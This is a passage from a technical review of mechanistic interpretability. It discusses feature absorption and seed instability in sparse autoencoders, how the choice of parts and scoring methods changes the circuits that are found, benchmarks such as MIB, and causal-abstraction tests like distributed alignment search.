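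Latent 1085, which activates on variants of the word "short", carried the S direction instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe's direction is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but on "short" it is about five times as active, so it contributes about as much of the S direction. Ablating latent 1085 affected the model's choice of first letter far more than ablating any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from latent 1085's direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

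The sparsity penalty explains why training produces this arrangement. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $u$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ is the direction for everything else about "short". The activation for "short" is $u + v$. Two separate latents would each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2, while a single latent along $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower when the general latent does not activate on "short". In a toy model with four known features, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another.

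They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Better training is unlikely to fix it. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derived conditions that any optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty must meet. Under these conditions, an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a latent for labradors and a latent for dogs if the first is active only when the second is. It has to make them mutually exclusive, either by splitting "dog" into breeds or by turning the dog latent off for labradors. So when a hierarchy is missing from an SAE, researchers cannot infer that it is missing from the network.

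The same saving is available whenever two latents are active together. Dorrell shows that, given unlimited latents, an optimal dictionary can have one for each direction from a central point to a data point. Splitting therefore ends with a list of the data rather than a natural list of parts.

### The same data with a different seed

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a seed. If there were one right dictionary and training found it, changing the seed would only reorder the latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M by training two SAEs with different seeds, each with about 32,000 latents, on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the two SAEs' latents one to one to maximise average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder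 directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. In an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared. Training more SAEs on Pythia helped slowly, and with nine, about 35 per cent of the latents in an average SAE still appeared in no other. The unmatched latents weren't all noise. One detected abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted very well where it would be active, yet the latent paired with it in the other SAE was almost unrelated.

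Agreement between SAEs depends heavily on their design. Leask and colleagues found that 94 per cent of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same size. Their dictionaries were mostly smaller and used a sparsity penalty instead of TopK, and they compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more than TopK SAEs.

The latents that fail to reappear may matter less than one would expect from how many there are. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most latents appeared in either nearly all runs or almost none. Because unstable latents are active less often, they removed four times as many of them as stable ones, yet removing the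 stable ones did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable latents also tended to detect fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

Individual unstable latents did not reappear across runs, but the lower-dimensional region they jointly occupied did. Different runs seem to produce different axes within the same region. This is much the same problem as choosing coordinates for the residual stream, which a dictionary was supposed to avoid.

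Good reconstruction does not guarantee agreement either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, 5 million tokens were enough to come close to the reference's reconstruction, but only 2 per cent of the latents strictly matched, rising to 29 per cent with 50 million tokens. They also proved that dictionaries converge as the training data grows, but the proof assumes that all the best solutions contain the same features, which the experiments with seeds call into question.

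### Latents as modules

Researchers adopted latents because they are much easier to label than neurons, but a plausible label is weak evidence of a module in both cases. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues (2025) in which SAEs trained on transformers with random weights still produced latents with plausible descriptions. Those transformers had learned nothing, so the patterns must have come from the text and the method. The texts that activate latent 6510 also don't show that it fails on "short".

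Modular subassembly also needs parts that recur in different mechanisms. The most reproducible latents reappear across dictionaries, but that is a different kind of recurrence. Large dictionaries are at a disadvantage here because their entries tend to be narrower, and a library of narrow entries is closer to a list of finished explanations. An entry for "blue" could have a role wherever colour matters, while one for "blue square" is useful only for blue squares.

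Latents fail most plainly on stable activity. Dorrell took an SAE trained on English web text and found no violation of his pairwise condition among 3,700 of its latents. He did find violations when he applied the same SAE to French or German Wikipedia or to computer code. One latent that had encoded islands and beaches in web text was active on nested indentation in code. An investigator who relied on the library's "islands and beaches" entry to explain how the model handles a program would be badly misled. Dorrell suggests using his conditions as a quick check for when a dictionary no longer fits the data, which would at least help investigators find where an entry stops being reliable.

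Combinations are easier to predict within one dictionary than across several. For a fixed prompt, the contributions in an attribution graph add up, and when Ameisen and colleagues perturbed latents in the original model, the effects were mostly of the kind expected from the graph. They warn that the replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original. In the stitching experiments, combining similar latents from separate dictionaries made the reconstruction worse, so an investigator has to find and remove the overlaps before pooling entries.

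### Better dictionaries, or a dictionary for the job

Some researchers have responded by changing the SAE. In 2025 Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activations by itself. Training then favours keeping a general latent in the innermost dictionary active on "short", because the specialised latents outside that dictionary cannot contribute to its reconstruction. Others have tried to make SAEs more stable across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new SAE with the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard SAE.

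Stability is useful because two laboratories could then refer to the same part. But a method can also reliably repeat an error such as absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found in every kind of SAE they tried.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most optimistic answer in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which offers a theory of when SAEs find real features. They assume that a model builds each representation from a long list of atomic features, with at most $K$ active at once and directions that do not overlap too much. They prove that if the features occur in enough different combinations, any shorter dictionary that is just as accurate must sometimes use at least twice as many entries for one text.

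Real dictionaries are probably shorter than the full list and only approximately accurate, so Peng and colleagues prove a second result for those. Number the atoms from the most common to the rarest, and let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active. The combined frequency of the atoms that a dictionary of size $m$ has no room for is at least

$$T(m) = \sum_{j > m} p_j,$$

and a nearly optimal dictionary recovers every atom for which $p_i \ge C\,T(m)$, where $C$ is a constant. A larger $m$ makes $T(m)$ smaller, so more atoms pass the test, starting with the most common. On this theory a small dictionary is incomplete but not arbitrary, and many of its entries should survive in every larger one.

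Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in dictionaries of all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different data shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, the figure was at most 15 per cent and usually close to zero.

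Their most surprising prediction was that general latents lost to splitting would return in still larger dictionaries. This happened with a latent for words beginning with "a". In a dictionary of 512 latents, it was active on 96 per cent of words beginning with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048, a separate "ab" latent had appeared, and the general one was active on only 24 per cent of those words. In the largest dictionaries, a latent for all words beginning with "a" was again easy to find.

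This differs from Dorrell's result, in which splitting never stops, because the two theories limit activity differently. Merging two active latents into one always lowers an L1 penalty. With a fixed number of active latents, merging helps only if there are too few to represent all the features in the input. Peng and colleagues found that the temporary loss of the letter "a" disappeared when they allowed small dictionaries as many active latents as large ones. But nobody knows the right number for a real network, and a high number has a drawback. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, first-letter latents in SAEs with many active latents missed fewer words but also responded to more of the wrong ones.

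The experiments are good evidence that SAE latents are not arbitrary, but they are less informative about mechanisms. They compare dictionaries with one another, or with known categories such as cities and species, so they can show that a feature is a stable way to describe the representations but not that the network computes with it. It is also unclear whether the results hold for activations in the middle of a language model, where researchers look for circuits.

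Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task, instead of relying on a single correct list. This is reasonable for someone who wants to detect a topic or remove a bias. When they measured how well a single latent could identify known properties of texts, such as the sentiment of a review, the effect of dictionary size varied between datasets. Someone assembling a mechanism would need each library entry to name the dictionary it came from, with its size, sparsity and training data, much as a biochemist records the conditions under which an enzyme was active. They would also have to choose a size before knowing the mechanism, and Leask and colleagues concede that their methods cannot be used to determine which size to choose.

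## Does the choice of parts change the mechanism that is found?

Sparse autoencoders with different sizes or random seeds produce different lists of parts for the same layer, and investigators can also use neurons, attention heads or MLP blocks as parts. They can translate a complete description of what a network does from one list to another without losing anything. But a circuit leaves out most of the network, so the choice of parts can affect which parts seem necessary, how many there are and which layers they are in.

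### Two exact accounts of one sum

Suppose a network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = a - b, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 = 2a.$$

An investigator who treats the units as the parts can ablate each in turn by setting it to zero. Without $h_1$ the output is $a - b$, and without $h_2$ it is $a + b$. Neither equals $2a$ in general, so both units are necessary. On this account, one unit adds $b$, the other subtracts it, and the two $b$ terms cancel in the output stage.

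A second investigator describes the same layer with different coordinates:

$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2) = a, \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 - h_2) = b.$$

The output is now $2u$. Setting $v$ to zero does not change the output, so $v$ is unused, and the network carries $a$ through the layer and doubles it.

| Part set to zero | Output when $a = 3$ and $b = 1$ |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| $h_1$ | 2 |
| $h_2$ | 4 |
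| $u$ | 0 |
| $v$ | 6 |

Both accounts give the right output for every input. They also predict the same result for every experiment, once the investigators translate it from one set of coordinates to the other. For example, setting $h_1$ to zero leaves $h_2 = a - b$, or $u = (a-b)/2$ and $v = -(a-b)/2$ in the second set of coordinates. The second account then predicts an output of $2u = a - b$, as the first does. This experiment removes one part in the first account but changes two parts at once in the second.

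The two investigators list different parts but describe the same algorithm. Their algorithms would differ if their accounts predicted different results for the same experiment.

The accounts stop being equivalent when the investigators shorten them. An account that keeps only $u$ is still exact, while one that keeps only $h_1$ gives $a + b$. If $a$ and $b$ vary independently around zero by similar amounts, the error of the second account has half the variance of the output. A circuit is a list of the most important parts, and translation preserves a complete description but not such a list.

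A nonlinearity removes much of the freedom to choose. If the network applies ReLU to each hidden unit before adding them, the output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u + v) + \mathrm{ReLU}(u - v).$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the hidden units are 4 and −2, and the output is 4. Setting $v$ to zero now lowers the output to 2, so $v$ is no longer idle. The second investigator can keep using $u$ and $v$, but has to recombine them into the original units, $u + v$ and $u - v$, to describe what happens next.

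But some of the freedom remains. When $a \ge |b|$, neither hidden unit is negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged and the output is again $2a$. Researchers who test only such inputs will find that $v$ is idle, and they will be right for those inputs. This matters because researchers look for circuits on a narrow set of prompts, which may include none that separate the two accounts.

### Coarse parts and fine parts

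Li and Subramani compared coarse parts (heads and MLP blocks) with fine ones (MLP neurons) in the same five models on the same six tasks. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B.

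They scored the parts by two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). Both multiply the change in a part's activity between the original prompt and an altered one by a gradient, which estimates how strongly the answer depends on that activity. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts. RelP calculates it once, treating some of the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers.

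In the main comparison, the circuit $C_i$ for prompt $i$ is the top-scoring 10 per cent of parts. The circuit $S$ for a task contains every part that appears in at least half of the circuits for its 1,000 prompts. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

To measure specificity, they ablated each task's circuit and tested the model on all six tasks, using 200 new prompts for each. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for $A$ is

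$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

A gap of zero means that ablating the circuit for addition harms addition no more than ablating the other tasks' circuits does.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

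Heads and MLP blocks recur across prompts, but also across tasks. Neurons distinguish between tasks, but few of them recur across the prompts of any one task. If a part must appear in 85 per cent of the prompt circuits, average reuse under EAP-IG is still 60.8 per cent for heads and MLP blocks but practically zero for neurons. Replacing activity with its average instead of zero gave much the same pattern.

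An investigator using the coarse list would conclude that a model adds numbers and answers science questions with largely the same parts, while one using the fine list would conclude that it uses almost entirely different parts. Both can be right, because if two tasks depend on different neurons in the same MLP block, their circuits share the block but not those neurons.

The small number of MLP blocks also explains much of the coarse result. A circuit containing a tenth of Gemma 2 2B's parts has 24 parts. For indirect-object prompts, about 22 of these are MLP blocks on average, and the whole model has only 26 MLP blocks. Any two circuits with 22 MLP blocks each must share at least 18 of them, whatever the tasks, so high reuse and low specificity are close to guaranteed. A fair random control for such a circuit is also hard to find, because only four MLP blocks are left to draw from.

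With RelP, which selects more heads, the specificity gap in the two Gemma models rises to about 13 points. In the Llama and Qwen models it stays close to zero under both methods. The EAP-IG circuits in the Llama and Qwen models are a better test because they contain dozens of heads, but they also include most of the MLP blocks. Ablating that many MLP blocks disrupts nearly everything a model does, so it reveals little about any one mechanism.

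Li and Subramani then separated the parts that two tasks share from those unique to one. Ablating the parts unique to a task usually harmed the other tasks about as much as its own, or more. For addition, however, ablating the unique parts removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks, so a coarse list of parts can sometimes isolate those that matter mainly to one task.

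In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the beginning-of-text marker, and the other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. Heads like these recur in many mechanisms, as modular subassembly requires, but adding one to a hypothesis does little to distinguish it from others.

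These results also affect how to interpret the 78 per cent overlap between the indirect-object and coloured-objects circuits in GPT-2 Medium. Li and Subramani object that shared parts may be ones every task needs, in which case the overlap is not evidence of a shared algorithm. This is a fair objection to overlap figures in general, but it is weaker here because Merullo and colleagues counted attention heads, while most of the parts common to all six tasks in Llama were MLP blocks. Merullo and colleagues also found much less overlap with two other tasks.

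### Features that change with the prompt

Li and Subramani also tested sparse-autoencoder (SAE) latents in Gemma 2 2B, using published SAEs with about 16,000 latents for the residual stream after each layer. Average reuse was 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for the model's neurons. Reuse of its heads and MLP blocks was at least 91 per cent on every task. The specificity gap for latents was 28.3 per cent of the model's original accuracy, close to the 29.7 per cent for neurons.

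Most of the improvement in reuse came from addition, where reuse rose from 4 to 41 per cent. SAEs four times as wide did no better on the three tasks tested. The clearest advantage of latents was that they gave smaller circuits. The average task circuit contained 226 latents, compared with 2,242 neurons, and ablating either set had a similar effect.

The comparison has two weaknesses. It ranks all the neurons but only those latents whose activity changes between the original and altered prompts, so the 10 per cent figures are not directly comparable. The experiment also holds each SAE's reconstruction error fixed while ablating latents. That error contains up to 53 per cent of the variance in a layer on these prompts, and any information in it survives the ablation.

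The indirect-object task shows how a model can use a consistent algorithm even when the parts involved vary from prompt to prompt. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent after ablating the 256 latents that recurred across prompts, but ablating each prompt's own top-scoring latents sharply lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while those that select the name differ between prompts.

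This would be expected if many of the latents represent particular names. A prompt about Anna and Peter would then use different latents from one about Maria and John, even if the network found and discarded the repeated name in the same way each time. The name mover heads can stay the same because a head's matrices work on many names. So low reuse among latents is weak evidence that the network has a different algorithm for each prompt. To describe the common algorithm, an investigator needs a part defined by its role, such as "the latent for the name that occurs once", which can be a different latent in each prompt.

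### The scoring method matters too

EAP-IG and RelP often select different parts, even when they start from the same list. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts in both divided by the number in either. For coarse circuits, made of heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task have an average index of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks have an average index of 0.56. Changing the scoring method therefore altered the coarse circuit more than changing the task did.

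The comparison is slightly biased against the scoring methods, because EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which makes its circuits overlap. Among neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task have an overlap index of 0.16, while circuits for different tasks barely overlap, except those for the two ARC sets. With fine parts, changing the task therefore makes more difference than changing the scoring method. But 0.16 is low agreement for two explanations of the same behaviour in the same model, so an entry in a library of modules would have to name the scoring method as well as the type of part.

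### On either side of an output matrix

Investigators can divide an MLP layer into its neurons, which come just before the output matrix, or into the coordinates of that matrix's output vector. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits made from each, which is a direct test of the choice of coordinates.

They used a benchmark on subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should be followed by "have" rather than "has". The altered prompt switches the subject between singular and plural. They scored every part of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-scoring parts, and replaced the rest with their averages. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained on 40 new pairs. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two parts.

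With an integrated-gradients score, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output coordinates. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, matching the SAEs for MLP outputs. Two Gemma models showed a similar pattern. These results are evidence against the common belief that circuits made of neurons must be too large to use.

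Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do better because they are a privileged basis. The arithmetic supports this, because the vector that a neuron adds to the stream usually has non-zero entries at many coordinates. Suppose one neuron carries the information that the subject is plural and writes along the direction

$$(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5),$$

and a later stage reads the information by taking the dot product with the same direction. The result is 1, and each output coordinate contributes 0.25 of it. A circuit of neurons needs one part to preserve the signal, while a circuit of output coordinates needs four. In a real layer, one neuron's signal can be spread over thousands.

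The choice of parts also affected where the mechanism seemed to be. The highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, whereas the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model. Some middle-layer neurons respond to the number of the noun, and some late ones respond to the form of the verb. One neuron in layer 17, for example, activates on plural nouns in several languages. This suggests that the model starts working out agreement before the last layers, though an investigator who saw only the output coordinates might conclude that it does so at the end.

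These accounts make different predictions. If the model determines agreement only in the last two layers, disabling the earlier plural neurons should have little effect on agreement. The accounts can differ even if the model has only one algorithm, because the investigators shortened two equivalent descriptions of the same layers, and the shortened versions suggest different mechanisms.

Two hundred reliable neurons could be consistent with Li and Subramani's reuse of 3.9 per cent. A tenth of Gemma 2 2B's neurons is about 24,000, so a few hundred could recur on every prompt and still be a tiny fraction of each circuit. Arora and colleagues also average the scores before choosing any neurons, which favours those that matter across prompts. The tasks differ too, since every agreement sentence depends on the same distinction between singular and plural, while the answer to an indirect-object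 sentence depends on which names it contains.

A short list of neurons is still not a complete mechanism. The agreement test leaves the attention heads intact, so the 200 neurons are sufficient only in combination with the heads. When Arora and colleagues searched for connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80 per cent faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit of this kind is hard to interpret without grouping its neurons.

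### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Researchers have also divided models into neurons and into transcoder latents to explain the same kind of reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a more direct connection between Dallas and Austin.

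They used a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the MLP neurons with sparsely active latents, and grouped the important latents by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" latents promote "Texas" latents, "capital" latents promote "say a capital" latents, and both branches promote "say Austin". The graph contains a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Arora and colleagues asked a different model the same kind of question, this time dividing the model into neurons. They used RelP to select 257 neurons for the Dallas prompt, then chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched the categories in the earlier study.

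| | Lindsey and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Parts | Latents from a dictionary of 30 million | MLP neurons |
| Grouping | Related latents, by hand | 23 of 257 neurons, by hand |
| Test of the "Texas" step | Replacing it with "California" gives "Sacramento" | Suppressing it gives other state capitals |

Interventions support the two-step account in both models. In Claude, inhibiting the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "capital" latents did the reverse. In Llama, steering any of the groups except "state" changed the model's top prediction. Arora and colleagues then scaled the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about different cities. This changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them, so the neuron's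 role was stable across prompts within this one task.

The agreement is encouraging because the studies used different models as well as different parts. But the results are not fully independent, since Arora and colleagues knew the categories in the earlier graph when they chose and grouped their 23 neurons. The other 234 neurons might fit a different account. Both methods hold attention patterns fixed, so neither could explain why the model attends where it does. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe the published cases as successes.

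The individual parts match less well than the groups. Llama's "Dallas" group has two neurons, one described as mainly about Houston and the other as about places in Texas generally. "Dallas" is a reasonable name for what they contribute on this prompt, but neither neuron is a Dallas detector in general. The two studies share a sequence of steps, from city to state to capital. Someone trying to reuse the result in a third model would do better to look for those steps than for a particular neuron or latent.

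The shortcut is a case where two accounts differ in algorithm and not just in parts. Replacing "Texas" with "California" should leave the answer unchanged if the model relied entirely on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, and should change it to "Sacramento" if the model relied entirely on the two steps. The answer did change to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step matters. However, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited latents by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activity, and such a strong intervention could also overwhelm a shortcut. The result therefore doesn't measure how much each route contributes without intervention.

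### Testing one algorithm with several lists of parts

To isolate the effect of the parts, researchers need to keep the model and the task the same. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that does this. It compares methods for finding circuits and, separately, methods for locating the variables of a hypothesised algorithm.

In the circuit comparison, a method can score either nodes or the edges between them. One measure is the average distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's over a range of circuit sizes, where 0 is perfect. On the indirect-object task in Llama 3.1 8B, random circuits scored 0.74, while attribution patching scored 0.29 when it selected nodes and 0.01 when it selected edges. On easy ARC questions, the scores were 0.69 for nodes and 0.11 for edges. Some of the advantage of edges comes from the benchmark counting a node as all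 of its outgoing edges, which makes a circuit of nodes reach any given size much sooner.

Mueller and colleagues also distinguish between finding parts that help with a task and reproducing everything the model does on it. These aims can lead to different circuits from the same list of parts. A negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the correct name in GPT-2 small, belongs in an account of the whole behaviour but would be a poor choice if the aim is to find only helpful parts.

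*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a later competition that used the same benchmark. Teams did well by combining scores from several attribution methods, and by discarding edges whose scores were positive on some samples and negative on others. Both approaches address problems that also appear in Li and Subramani's work, where scoring methods disagreed and parts varied between prompts.

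The second part of the benchmark separates parts from algorithms more directly. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model works out the position of the correct answer and then retrieves the letter at that position. Each method must find something in the residual stream that behaves like one of these two variables, the position or the letter.

Suppose one prompt labels its options A to D, and the fourth is correct. Another labels its options K to N, and the second is correct. The experimenter runs both prompts, then copies the candidate parts' activity from the second run into the first. The model should then answer "B" if those parts carry the position of the answer, "L" if they carry the letter itself, and still "D" if they carry neither. The score is the percentage of swaps in which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts.

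Mueller and colleagues applied the test to several sets of parts. Three came from methods that don't use the hypothesis: the ordinary coordinates of the stream, the directions found by principal component analysis, and SAE latents. For each of these, they trained a mask to select the entries that best matched the variable. The fourth method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a new set of perpendicular directions to behave like the variable. The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B in the layer where each method did best. The last column is for addition, where the variable records whether to carry a one.

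| Parts | Letter of the answer, easy ARC | Position of the answer, easy ARC | Carrying the one, addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from DAS | 99% | 84% | 65% |
| Ordinary coordinates | 100% | 82% | 58% |
| Principal components | 100% | 83% | 56% |
| SAE latents | 94% | 67% | 55% |

SAE latents did no better than ordinary coordinates in any column. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they are axes of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. Although the axes are arbitrary, a mask can select many coordinates at once, and together these may contain a variable that no single coordinate represents. The result is evidence against using this group of published SAEs to locate these variables, but it doesn't show that a stream coordinate is a good module on its own.

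The position of the answer is a better test of the parts than the letter, because swapping the whole vector would transfer both variables and a method has to separate them to get the position right. DAS, ordinary coordinates and principal components did this about equally well in their best layers. Averaged across layers, DAS scored 74 per cent, slightly ahead of principal components at 72 and coordinates at 69, while SAE latents scored 55. In this case, changing the parts affected how clearly the algorithm appeared, but most of the sets of parts supported the same algorithm.

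The results for addition are different. The hypothesised algorithm carries a one for 17 + 25 but not for 30 + 47, so transferring this variable from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Gemma 2 2B, each method's best layer scored only between 35 and 44 per cent. When several very different lists of parts do equally badly, the problem is more likely to be the hypothesised algorithm than the parts. The model may add numbers in some other way, or it may carry the one at a place that the experiment didn't examine.

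DAS also reverses the usual order of investigation, in which researchers choose parts such as neurons or SAE latents and then look for a mechanism. Researchers using DAS first propose an algorithm and then train the parts to fit it. This resembles Darden's schema instantiation, in which an investigator specifies a role and then looks for something that fills it. DAS doesn't require researchers to choose the right dictionary in advance, but it can only test algorithms that somebody has already thought of.

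Arad and colleagues report that one team in the 2025 competition improved on the benchmark's results with low-dimensional and non-linear projections. A more flexible method can find variables that a simpler one misses, but it may also construct parts that make a mistaken algorithm fit. Held-out prompts provide some protection, especially when they include names or combinations that were absent from training. A stronger test would be to use the same parts, without retraining them, to predict what happens on a different task, since someone assembling a mechanism from known modules would need them to do that.

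## Can incompatible mechanisms pass the same tests in one network?

Researchers who agree on a list of parts can still propose different mechanisms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate mechanism, to see how many would pass the tests. They call two explanations incompatible if both account for the same behaviour at the same level of detail but give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

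Their main example computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, and the neurons are the parts throughout.

### Thousands of explanations for XOR

Méloux and colleagues divide interpretability research into two strategies. In the where-then-what strategy, researchers find a circuit that reproduces a behaviour and then work out what its parts do, as Wang and colleagues did for the indirect-object task. In the what-then-where strategy, they start with an algorithm and search the network for places that hold its variables. Modular subassembly belongs with what-then-where because the investigator has a hypothesis before the search begins.

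For where-then-what, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a standalone network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. The average circuit had about 536 such labelings, for a total of 45,543 explanations. For what-then-where, they tried only two algorithms. Both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

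Some of these differences are less serious than the totals suggest. In a second network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 logical formulas for XOR, and four fitted perfectly. Two of the four are

$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\big((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\big).$$

These formulas fit the same neurons, and the second is the first with 0 and 1 swapped in each intermediate variable. Few people would call them incompatible mechanisms.

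Other labels differ only in cases that never arise. In one circuit from the second network, a first-layer neuron computes NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1) and another computes NOR (1 only when both inputs are 0). A neuron in the next layer receives both results. "Not the first" and "neither the first nor the second" are both consistent labels for it. They disagree only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input can produce. An experimenter could create this case by combining the NAND neuron's activation from a run on the inputs 1 and 1 with the NOR neuron's activation from a run on 0 and 0. That would decide between these two labels, but not between labels that result from different thresholds between "low" and "high" activation.

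Many explanations remain even after allowing for this. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one way of locating an algorithm.

### Swapping a variable between two runs

The tests for what-then-where come from the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables such that changing a variable has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network.

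Suppose a network receives three positive whole numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and computes $(a+b)c$ with two hidden units:

$$h_1 = a + b + c, \qquad h_2 = a + b - c, \qquad y = \tfrac{1}{4}(h_1^2 - h_2^2) = (a+b)c.$$

An investigator proposes that the network first finds the sum $s = a + b$ and then multiplies it by $c$. To test this, the investigator uses activation patching, here called an interchange intervention, to copy part of a source run's activity into a base run. The base input $(1, 2, 4)$ has a sum of 3 and an output of 12. The source input $(5, 1, 3)$ has a sum of 6. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the base run's sum with the source's should produce $6 \times 4 = 24$.

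| Copied from the source run | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7, −1 | 12 |
| $h_1$ | 9, −1 | 20 |
| $h_2$ | 7, 3 | 10 |
| $(h_1 + h_2)/2$ | 10, 2 | 24 |

Neither hidden unit holds the sum, but the direction halfway between them does. Researchers call the percentage of successful swaps the interchange intervention accuracy.

DAS, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, finds such a direction automatically. The investigator chooses how many dimensions the variable may occupy. DAS then starts from some rotation of the layer's axes, performs many swaps along the new axes, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. In this example, the search should settle on axes turned by 45 degrees.

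### When the map can be anything

DAS translates a layer's activations into new coordinates with a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if this alignment map can be any reversible function.

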